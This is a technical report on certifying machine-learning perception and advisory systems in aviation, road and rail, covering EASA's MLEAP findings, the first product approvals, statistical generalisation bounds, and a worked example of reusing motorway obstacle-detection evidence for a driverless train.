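EASA's MLEAP project tested methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives in the Concept Paper. Airbus Protect, LNE and the software company Numalis worked on data quality, generalisation and robustness for two years and reported in May 2024. The findings are the contractors' opinion and don't bind EASA. Numalis sells a tool for formally analysing neural networks, so it had a commercial interest in one of the families of methods the project assessed.

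The researchers used three aviation tasks. The first was to transcribe air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of no more than 10% of words wrong despite noise, accents and fast speech. The second was to find dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in which a neural network has to reproduce the contents of large lookup tables.

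The targets show how hard it is to turn a technical measure into a safety requirement. If word errors were independent, a system that just met the 10% target would get about 35% of ten-word instructions entirely right (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The target also counts a wrong "please" the same as a wrong digit in an altitude, though only the wrong digit could be dangerous. Belkacem and colleagues make the same point about damage detection, where the meaning of "95% accuracy" depends on how the 5% of wrong results are distributed.

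#### Data completeness

The researchers drew on more than 80 publications and tools and identified more than 15 factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. Ideally, a method would measure each factor separately, but none of the methods they tried could isolate even a few.

Most of the tools had another purpose, so the researchers had to build indicators from more general measures, such as the similarity between samples. If nearly every new picture closely resembles one already in the data set, the set is probably dense in the areas it covers. But this measure can't reveal an area that nobody has photographed. The methods gave useful results for tables of numbers and for images, but not for speech. Belkacem and colleagues call the results encouraging but stress that no method is enough alone and that all need rigorous expert analysis.

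#### Generalisation

EASA's full report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes precise generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks in aviation tasks, which give some confidence that performance on the test set will carry over to new data. The bounds were inconclusive for deep networks. Some measures based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them could choose the worse of two models. On ACAS Xu, two techniques for correcting unbalanced data did not clearly improve generalisation.

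#### Robustness

The project compared three families of methods for assessing robustness. Statistical methods run the model on many samples and calculate its performance. Empirical methods rely on field trials, benchmarks and human judgement. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that the model's output stays within limits.

Abstract interpretation, a formal method, calculates with ranges instead of single values. For example, suppose a tiny network reports an obstacle when its score, 2a − b, is at least 0.5. An image with a = 0.60 and b = 0.40 scores 0.80. If noise can shift each value by up to 0.05, the score can't fall below 2 × 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.65, so the network will still report the obstacle. This one calculation covers every possible version of the image with noise up to that limit, which testing cannot do.

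The method may fail to prove something that is true, because the calculation does not fully track how the values depend on one another, and the ranges therefore tend to widen from layer to layer in a deep network. Each proof also applies only to small changes around one image, so even if the company proved a result for each of the 3,000 encounters in its test set, it would learn nothing certain about the next mast.

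Belkacem and colleagues judged statistical methods suitable for checking the stability of the training algorithm, the trained model and the installed model. They considered formal methods suitable for the two models but probably not for the training algorithm, which is too large. They thought empirical methods gave limited confidence and suggested using them mainly for functions of low criticality. The team made these ratings before running its experiments, and concluded from the experiments that EASA's requirements on stability and robustness are workable if developers combine methods.

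### The first products

#### The Collins cruise-level function

Collins Aerospace has taken a trained model furthest through the FAA's process. In its altitude recommender, a small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose a function at DAL D to work out what evidence a neural network needs without putting flights at much risk.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network, its intended use and its ODD, then the data and the training procedure, including the tools and settings. It ended with test results to show that the model met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA assessed the white paper within its existing certification framework, and the resulting issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

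Bezzecchi and colleagues take the project as proof that existing processes can accommodate new algorithms. One of them, Cofer, works for Collins, and their account gives no error rates that an outsider could check. The case was also unusually easy, because the conventional algorithm presumably gave Collins a correct answer to compare with each output of the network, and the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. The developer of an obstacle detector has no such algorithm, and when the detector misses an obstacle, the pilot gets no warning to evaluate.

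#### ADIMA

In the ADIMA study, Luettig and colleagues applied EASA's Concept Paper to a real design. Because the Concept Paper lacks detailed guidelines for satisfying its objectives, the researchers had to choose their own methods, and they also judged whether those methods were good enough. The study is therefore good evidence that engineers can carry out EASA's development process, but it can't show that an authority would accept the result.

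#### EASA's first approvals

Since 2024, EASA's first approval of a system with a trained model has been expected in about a year. In October 2024, Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said that the agency's framework would enable the certification of a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

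The leading candidates were two versions of a Daedalean system that uses cameras to detect other aircraft, one for aeroplanes (PilotEye) and one for helicopters. The trade publication AIN (2025) reported in June that the company was seeking approval at DAL C from both EASA and the FAA, with each authority validating the other's work at the same time. The authorities had completed two of four audits, which normally cover planning, development, verification and final review, in that order, so the evidence on the model's performance was probably still to come. In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA said PilotEye was still undergoing certification.

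Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway overrun alerting as a possible first application, followed by traffic detection, within twelve months. In July 2026 EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 airliner. But AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms", which could be ordinary physics calculations. It would therefore be wrong to count this as the first approval of machine learning.

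EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work for aviation authorities lists guidance, rulemaking and research but no approved product. At its AI conference that month, EASA presented demonstrations of ten systems chosen from 50 entries, according to Ryan. No public announcement yet shows that EASA has approved a product containing a trained model, so nobody outside the current projects knows how much evidence it will consider sufficient for an objective such as LM-04.

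### Can a developer meet every EASA objective?

Some engineers object that certain EASA objectives can be checked only by experiment, or not at all. EASA's own research provides the best support for this objection. MLEAP's bounds for deep networks were inconclusive, which is the basis for saying that some objectives can be checked only by experiment. The claim that some can't be checked at all rests on a remark by Belkacem and colleagues that objectively estimating completeness or representativeness requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of whatever the data describe. They didn't conclude that the objectives were impossible to meet, and they proposed a six-step development process for meeting them.

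A simple bound shows why large networks cause trouble. If a network has k weights and each takes up 16 bits, there are 2¹⁶ᵏ possible networks, and training could pick any of them. For n independent images, the difference between the error on the training data and the true error is then, with probability 1 − δ, at most

ε = √[(16k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

If the developer measures the error on a test set that played no part in training or selection, only one network is in question. The term with k disappears, leaving

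ε = √[ln(2/δ) / 2n].

The table gives the margins for one million images at 95% confidence.

| Data used | Weights in the network | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 100 | 2.4 |
| Training set | 1,000 | 7.4 |
| Training set | 10,000 | 24 |
| Training set | 1,000,000 | 235 |
| Test set | Any number | 0.14 |

A margin of 235 points says nothing, since an error rate can't exceed 100%. More refined formulas give tighter bounds, and MLEAP obtained useful ones for moderately sized networks, but a developer with a deep network will probably have to rely on the test set. (When errors are rare, sharper calculations also reduce the test-set margin. The 0.9% figure for the obstacle detector comes from one of these.)

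For now, EASA accepts generalisation bounds derived from a large test set. Such a bound is a valid statistical guarantee for a network of any size. Testing conventional software has always been experimental too, and structural coverage never provided a failure probability. The guarantee requires independent images, test conditions that match those in service and a test set that the developer hasn't already used to improve the model. An assessor can check these requirements through the data records.

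The reply is weaker for completeness. The company can check whether its images cover every combination of weather, light and distance in the ODD, but it can't check whether the ODD includes everything that matters. In joint work by EASA and Daedalean, an aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* explains that the detector's training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. A data set could cover every combination of weather, light and distance and still contain no traffic cones.

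In the objective's defence, nobody can prove a list of conventional requirements complete either. Aviation copes with this through reviews, hazard analysis and monitoring in service. MLEAP's proposal is similar: the ODD guides the first collection of data, and the trained model's mistakes then show where the data need work. Explainability methods can help, and the researchers used them to trace the cone error. So developers can do useful work towards completeness, but they can't demonstrate it as they can a miss rate. The criticism is right on this point, and because EASA relies on expert judgement, two assessors may stop the search at different places.

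### Accepted and proposed methods

Strictly speaking, a method is "accepted" only when an authority has recognised it. Aviation authorities have accepted methods for the conventional equipment around a model and, in the United States, for one advisory function. The Concept Paper still provides only anticipated means of compliance for everything specific to machine learning.

| Subject | Main method | Standing | Main difficulty |
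|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software and hardware | DO-178C and DO-254 | Accepted by EASA and the FAA | Doesn't cover learned behaviour |
| Collins cruise-level function | Evidence agreed in the issue paper | Accepted by the FAA for that function | Only a precedent for others |
| Performance (LM-09) | Statistical testing | Anticipated | Needs independent, representative data |
| Generalisation (LM-04, LM-14) | Bound from a large test set | Anticipated | Theoretical bounds fail for deep networks |
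| Completeness and representativeness | ODD grid, similarity measures, expert review | Anticipated | No method is enough alone |
| Stability of training (LM-11) | Repeated training runs | Anticipated | Formal proof is probably out of reach |
| Stability of the model (LM-12) | Statistical tests and formal proofs | Anticipated | Proofs hold only near the tested inputs |
| Adverse conditions (LM-13) | Sampling of rare and difficult cases | Anticipated | Nobody can list every case |
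| Installed model (IMP-08 to IMP-10) | Repeated tests on the on-board computer | Anticipated | Small changes can hide in the totals |

Dmitriev and colleagues' analysis suggests that accepted standards could also cover other Level D models, but the certification authority would still have to agree with their reading before an applicant could rely on it. A carmaker can use ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS or UL 4600 without waiting for an authority to recognize them, but doing so gives it no presumption of compliance.

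Publication of ED-324 won't by itself change the third column of the table. EASA would have to recognise the standard in an acceptable means of compliance, and the FAA would have to recognise it in an advisory circular, as both did for DO-178C. Either authority could attach conditions, and a requirement for extra evidence on the deployed model is likely given the FAA's objection.

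## Carrying guidance and evidence from one field to another

A company that wants to use a camera to detect obstacles on railway track will find no rail document comparable to EASA's Concept Paper or ISO/PAS 8800. It can borrow guidance from another field on what to check, such as whether the test data are independent of the training data. It can also borrow evidence, such as a car maker's measured miss rate, but evidence needs much closer scrutiny than guidance because it describes one product in one setting.

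### Guidance outside civil aviation and road vehicles

| Field | Text of its own on machine learning | Where it looks for more | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Informative annex to the software standard; German specifications on terms and the ODD | ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS, aviation drafts | No requirements for learned safety functions |
| Medical devices | IEEE 2801 and IEEE 2802 | ISO 14971 for risk management | The IEEE texts mainly cover data |
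| Nuclear power | US regulator's strategic plan | Safety cases | No objectives for developers |
| Shipping | Guidance note from a classification society | EU AI Act, ISO/IEC standards | Integration into larger systems |
| Space | Research guidelines | EASA and FAA guidance, EU AI Act | Data unlike the training data |
| Military aviation | Proposal for a NATO agreement | EASA's Concept Paper | Hostile attack, secret data, law of armed conflict |

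Europe's current rail software standard, EN 50716, mentions AI, but *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) found that the standard gives no guidance on when developers may use AI or how to certify it. CENELEC's draft amendment, *Railway Applications* (2026), which was open for comment until 26 June 2026, adds explanatory notes on AI but no new technical requirements. BSI, the British standards body, lists examples of non-safety-critical uses among the amendment's planned contents, so it will probably be of little help to developers of obstacle detectors.

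Current practice is just as cautious. Engineers at the train maker Alstom report that railways use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They think rail can adopt methods for robustness, explainability and the ODD that other industries have already developed. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey from October, found no standardised route to certification. Rail's own new texts include two German specifications, DIN DKE SPEC 99002 on terminology and 99004 on the ODD. Both came out of safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless regional trains, according to VDE's *Schlussbericht safe.trAIn*.

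For medical devices, Hussain and colleagues point to IEEE 2801 and IEEE 2802, two 2022 standards that set objectives for the data used for medical models. The US Food and Drug Administration can also approve planned changes to a model in advance, under a "predetermined change control plan". Transport authorities could study that arrangement, since a new set of weights in an aircraft normally needs its own evidence.

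*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) reports that nuclear regulators recognise the need for rules on AI but have taken few concrete steps. The most significant guidance they know of is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan, which classifies degrees of automation and prepares the regulator's own staff and procedures. Developers can't use it as a list of objectives to meet. The nuclear industry uses safety cases, as the aviation and car industries do, but the AI examples that Verma and Williams found were few, narrow and hypothetical.

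Shipping has a fuller text, *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), from Bureau Veritas, a classification society (a company that checks ships against technical rules). It covers the operating context, risk, data, model development and monitoring, but excludes language models and the integration of a model into a larger system. A shipbuilder could use it to assess a collision-warning camera by itself, but would need another document to show that the camera works safely with the ship's radar and steering.

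*Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, by Ignacio Vidal Franco (Boeing) and Neophytides (2026), draws on EASA and FAA guidance and the EU AI Act. The barriers it lists include evaluating a model on data unlike its training data and providing a conventional fallback for when the model fails. A satellite has nobody on board to take over, so the fallback matters more than it does for a model that advises a pilot.

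Military aviation provides the most detailed test of borrowed objectives. In *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart (2023) applied EASA's draft objectives for Levels 1 and 2 to a system that helps an operator guide a tanker's refuelling boom towards another aircraft, and found gaps in eight of the ten groups of objectives. For example, an enemy may attack the model, and images of enemy aircraft may be secret or unobtainable. The ethical assessment must also consider the law of armed conflict, and a mission operator may work alongside the pilots.

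Several of these gaps hardly affect refuelling, because an air force can photograph its own fleet, but they matter more for a system that identifies targets. Capdevila Llompart concludes that civil guidance is "necessary but not sufficient" and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement to supplement it. Nobody had built the refuelling system, so the study can show where the objectives are incomplete but not whether a developer could meet them.

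### One shared process or several

If every field needs much the same checks on data and training, a single process would avoid a lot of duplicated work. Kaakai and colleagues offer the lifecycle behind ED-324 to other fields. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) recommends ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive document, to aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers as an interim measure. The paper argues that it has "relatively little content unique to automotive".

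Kaakai and colleagues are promoting their own lifecycle. Joyce and colleagues have less of a stake, but they don't report moving a trained model from one field to another. Their real-world example of a safety argument is for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. This example supports reusing safety arguments more than it supports reusing guidance on machine learning.

The safe.trAIn project gives better evidence because its engineers did carry guidance across. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) combined the rail standard EN 50126 with AMLAS and a general ISO/IEC framework to assure an obstacle detector. They listed 22 AI safety concerns, such as wrong labels, overfitting and lack of robustness, and identified suitable methods for showing that 17 of them were under control.

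The project could not show that synthetic images were close enough to real ones or that the model was reliable in corner cases. It also did not address uncertainty in the model's outputs, and had not yet applied existing methods for detecting changes in the data during service. None of these problems is specific to trains, so a solution found for cars could help rail too, which supports a shared process. The engineers set aside another concern, changes in what counts as an obstacle, reasoning that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That may be too relaxed, since new kinds of object, such as electric scooters, do end up on tracks.

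Supporters of separate processes point out that approval regimes accept different kinds of proof. Filip (2022), in *Synergies between road and rail transport*, gives an example from outside machine learning. EGNOS is a European system that makes satellite positioning accurate and reliable enough for aircraft. Its aviation safety case can't be used to certify a train control system under EN 50129, even though the satellites and signals are the same. Filip proposes treating EGNOS as a "pre-existing" item and giving rail engineers a safety manual with everything they need to integrate it. They can then reuse the facts about EGNOS in a new safety argument.

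People also have different roles in each field. A car maker might argue that a model sees at least as well as a competent driver. That benchmark doesn't work well in rail, because a train takes so long to stop. Thomas and Conrad cite research in which train drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility, so a train whose detector matched the driver could still hit most obstacles. Driverless metros are a poor benchmark too, since they run in a protected environment.

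The safe response to a doubtful image also differs. A train can usually brake to a stop, and the signalling keeps other trains away. As Filip explains, a train may move only when it has permission, while a car may move unless something forbids it. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. A monitor that halts the vehicle whenever the model's confidence is low could therefore work well on a train but be dangerous in a car.

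Even the notation for redundancy can mislead. Filip notes that IEC 61508 associates "one out of two" (1oo2) with safety and "two out of two" (2oo2) with availability, while EN 50129 does the opposite. Suppose two independent cameras each miss 1% of obstacles. If an alarm from either camera stops the train, the pair misses an obstacle only when both cameras miss it, which happens with 0.01% of obstacles. If an all-clear from either camera lets the train continue, the pair misses an obstacle when at least one camera does, which happens with 1.99% of obstacles. An engineer who copies "1oo2" from one standard to the other could build a system that misses about 200 times as many obstacles as intended.

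The two sides are mostly talking about different levels of the system. ISO/PAS 8800 has little content specific to cars partly because it leaves vehicle hazards to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It also requires developers to follow ISO 26262 for hardware faults and conventional design errors. Rail assessors don't use ISO 26262, so a train maker that adopted the whole text would have to replace those requirements with EN 50126 and EN 50129. The case for sharing guidance is strong for data, training and model tests, but weak for hazards, acceptable risk, the human role and the safe state, which each field should work out for itself.

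### A road example that already borrows

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the automotive guidance to a camera system that recognises traffic signs on British roads. The example is illustrative, does not document an approved product, and goes through the lifecycle only once. Hawkins also led the work on AMLAS, and the example uses the same data properties and types of data set as AMLAS, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

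The example starts with the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this with the vehicle's speed and braking and the number of images the camera takes to derive requirements for the model. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of images when the sign is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. A requirement on false alarms is badly worded. Where there is no sign, the component must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that false alarms may occur in at most 1% of images, but the requirement could be read literally as allowing them in 99%.

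Engineers then convert these requirements into a minimum "mean average precision" (a combined score for finding objects and locating them) of 0.90. The model must achieve this score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 types of sign, but the data set has only about 52,000 images. The data requirement excludes combinations that can't occur. Even so, real images can't cover every combination, so Hawkins adds synthetic ones.

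The example borrows three times. First, its images come from German roads, so the developer removes signs that Britain doesn't use. The images still lack any British signs that don't appear on German roads, although another requirement calls for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations.

Second, the images come from a different camera. Hawkins accepts them because the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. But the requirement also covers how the camera is mounted, which isn't part of this justification. If one camera is on a car's roof and the other behind its windscreen, the same sign will appear at a different angle in each camera's images.

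The third kind of reuse is the safest because the developer doesn't rely on any of the original model's test results. The developer takes a model that was used in an autonomous lorry, trains it further and tests the new model. Starting from the original model's weights only saves training time.

Even a good test result can be hard to reuse. In the fog test, the model achieves the required score until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's own scale. Another company would have to find out what visibility in metres 0.5 represents before comparing it with its own operational design domain (ODD).

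### From the motorway to the railway

Suppose a supplier has built a camera system that detects people, animals and fallen objects on motorways, and has kept the same kinds of records as in the traffic-sign example. A rail company wants to use it on a driverless train that runs at up to 60 km/h on a branch line. The rail company could sort the records as follows.

| Record | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
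| Plan for managing data | Reuse | The steps don't depend on the vehicle |
| Labeller training and spot checks | Reuse | The same errors occur in both fields |
| Log of development decisions | Reuse | It explains how the model came about |
| Patterns for the safety argument | Reuse | The company fills in its own claims |
| Images of people and animals | Check | Viewpoint, distance and background may differ |
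| Labels | Check | They may not show whether an object is on the track |
| Trained model | Check | It may be a good starting point for more training |
| Method for adding synthetic fog | Check | Nobody has compared it with images from a train |
| List of known weaknesses | Check | Most will carry over, but the railway may add others |
| Safety requirements | Redo | Hazards and stopping distances differ |
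| Definition of the ODD | Redo | It describes roads |
| Data requirements | Redo | They follow from the ODD and safety requirements |
| Verification data and results | Redo | They test the old requirements |
| Validation in the vehicle | Redo | The train has different brakes, controls and safe states |

The rail company can keep the old verification results as background information, but not as proof that the new requirements are met. It also can't keep the position tolerance unchanged. If the motorway system allows an error of up to 1.2 metres in a person's position, a passenger waiting on a platform could appear to be on the track, and the train would brake for no reason. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals for such systems.

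Stopping distance is the biggest difference. If a vehicle travels at speed v, starts to slow after a delay t and then brakes at a constant rate a, it stops within

d = vt + v²/2a.

The table assumes that the car brakes at 6 m/s² after one second and the train at 0.7 m/s² after two seconds.

| Vehicle | Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 130 km/h | 145 m |
| Train | 40 km/h | 110 m |
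| Train | 60 km/h | 230 m |
| Train | 100 km/h | 610 m |

The motorway system has to detect obstacles about 145 metres away, but the branch-line train has to detect them at 230 metres or more, where a person appears much smaller in the image.

The supplier's test set has 12,000 images, each from a separate encounter with an obstacle. The model missed 36 obstacles, or 0.3%, which meets the limit of 0.5%. The supplier can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for this mix of images is below about 0.4%, so the result is sound for the motorway.

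| Distance to obstacle | Images | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 230 m | 9,000 | 12 | 0.13% |
| 230 m or more | 3,000 | 24 | 0.8% |
| Total | 12,000 | 36 | 0.3% |

At full speed, the train depends on the results for the 3,000 long-range images. The good results at shorter distances don't help, because by then the train can't stop in time. The long-range images contain 24 of the misses, a rate of 0.8%, which is above the 0.5% limit. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the true rate is above about 0.55% with 95% confidence.

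The 0.5% limit also comes from the motorway, so the rail company has to derive its own. Thomas and Conrad report that safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. The long-range result of 24 misses in 3,000 images, or 0.8%, is below that target, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.1% at the same confidence level, so the company would need more long-range tests. Sensor faults and late outputs also count towards the target, which leaves less than 1% for the model.

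Converting such a target into a rail safety integrity level (SIL) also requires knowing how often the train meets an obstacle. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues argue that AI models, which typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, fall short of the hazard rates for SILs. Accuracy is a share of cases, while a hazard rate is the number of failures per hour. If a train meets an obstacle once every 10,000 hours and the detector misses 1% of them, dangerous failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. With an obstacle every 100 hours, the rate is 100 times higher and falls outside the SIL scale.

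The supplier's results were useful only because somebody had recorded the distance in each image. Thomas and Conrad recommend a more systematic approach, in which developers divide the ODD into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, and check the data and the model's performance in each one. "A person 230 to 300 metres away in light rain" could be one such part. This makes evidence easier to transfer, because the new user can pick out the relevant parts and see which ones are missing. It doesn't help with conditions that neither the original developer nor the new user thought of.

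The rail company could train the model on more long-range images, add another sensor or lower the speed. At 40 km/h, the train stops within 110 metres, a shorter distance than the motorway car needs. Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes a German project, AutomatedTrain, that limits driverless runs to 40 km/h, without passengers and under the full supervision of the European train control system. Because that system keeps trains apart, the engineers don't have to consider collisions between trains when they design object detection. Starting with such limited use lets a railway gather its own evidence before it relies on the model at higher speeds.

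### A checklist for borrowed evidence

An assessor who receives evidence from another field can work through these questions:

1. Is it the same product? Compare the model's weights, the camera, its mounting and the on-board computer. If anyone has retrained the model, the old test results apply only to the old version.
2. Where does the limit come from? The applicant should derive it from the hazards of the new use, even if the number turns out to be the same.
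3. How do the two ODDs differ? Compare them parameter by parameter, including distance, speed, viewpoint and weather, and list every value that occurs only in the new one.
4. Are there results for each condition? If the applicant has only a total, ask for the underlying records. Without them, the total can't support a claim about a different mix of conditions.
5. Does the part that matters pass? Recalculate the result for the conditions that the new product depends on, with a confidence bound. Count separate encounters rather than images from the same one.
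6. What happens when the model fails or is unsure? Check that the new vehicle can reach a safe state, and that the people in the old safety argument still exist and have time to act.
7. Do the words and grades mean the same thing? Ask the applicant to translate terms such as "validation", "ODD" and "1oo2", and don't accept a direct conversion between assurance levels.
8. Did the original developer borrow too? Trace images, labels and starting weights back to their first source, and check the reason for accepting each one.
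9. Which problems did the original developer leave open? Ask for the list of known weaknesses and for any concern that lacked a suitable test.
10. Has anyone tested the product in its new setting? Look for a fresh test set from people who did not develop the model, with enough difficult cases to test the new limit.
11. Will the information keep coming? The applicant needs access to the supplier's records and a commitment that the supplier will report faults it discovers later, including faults in the original field.
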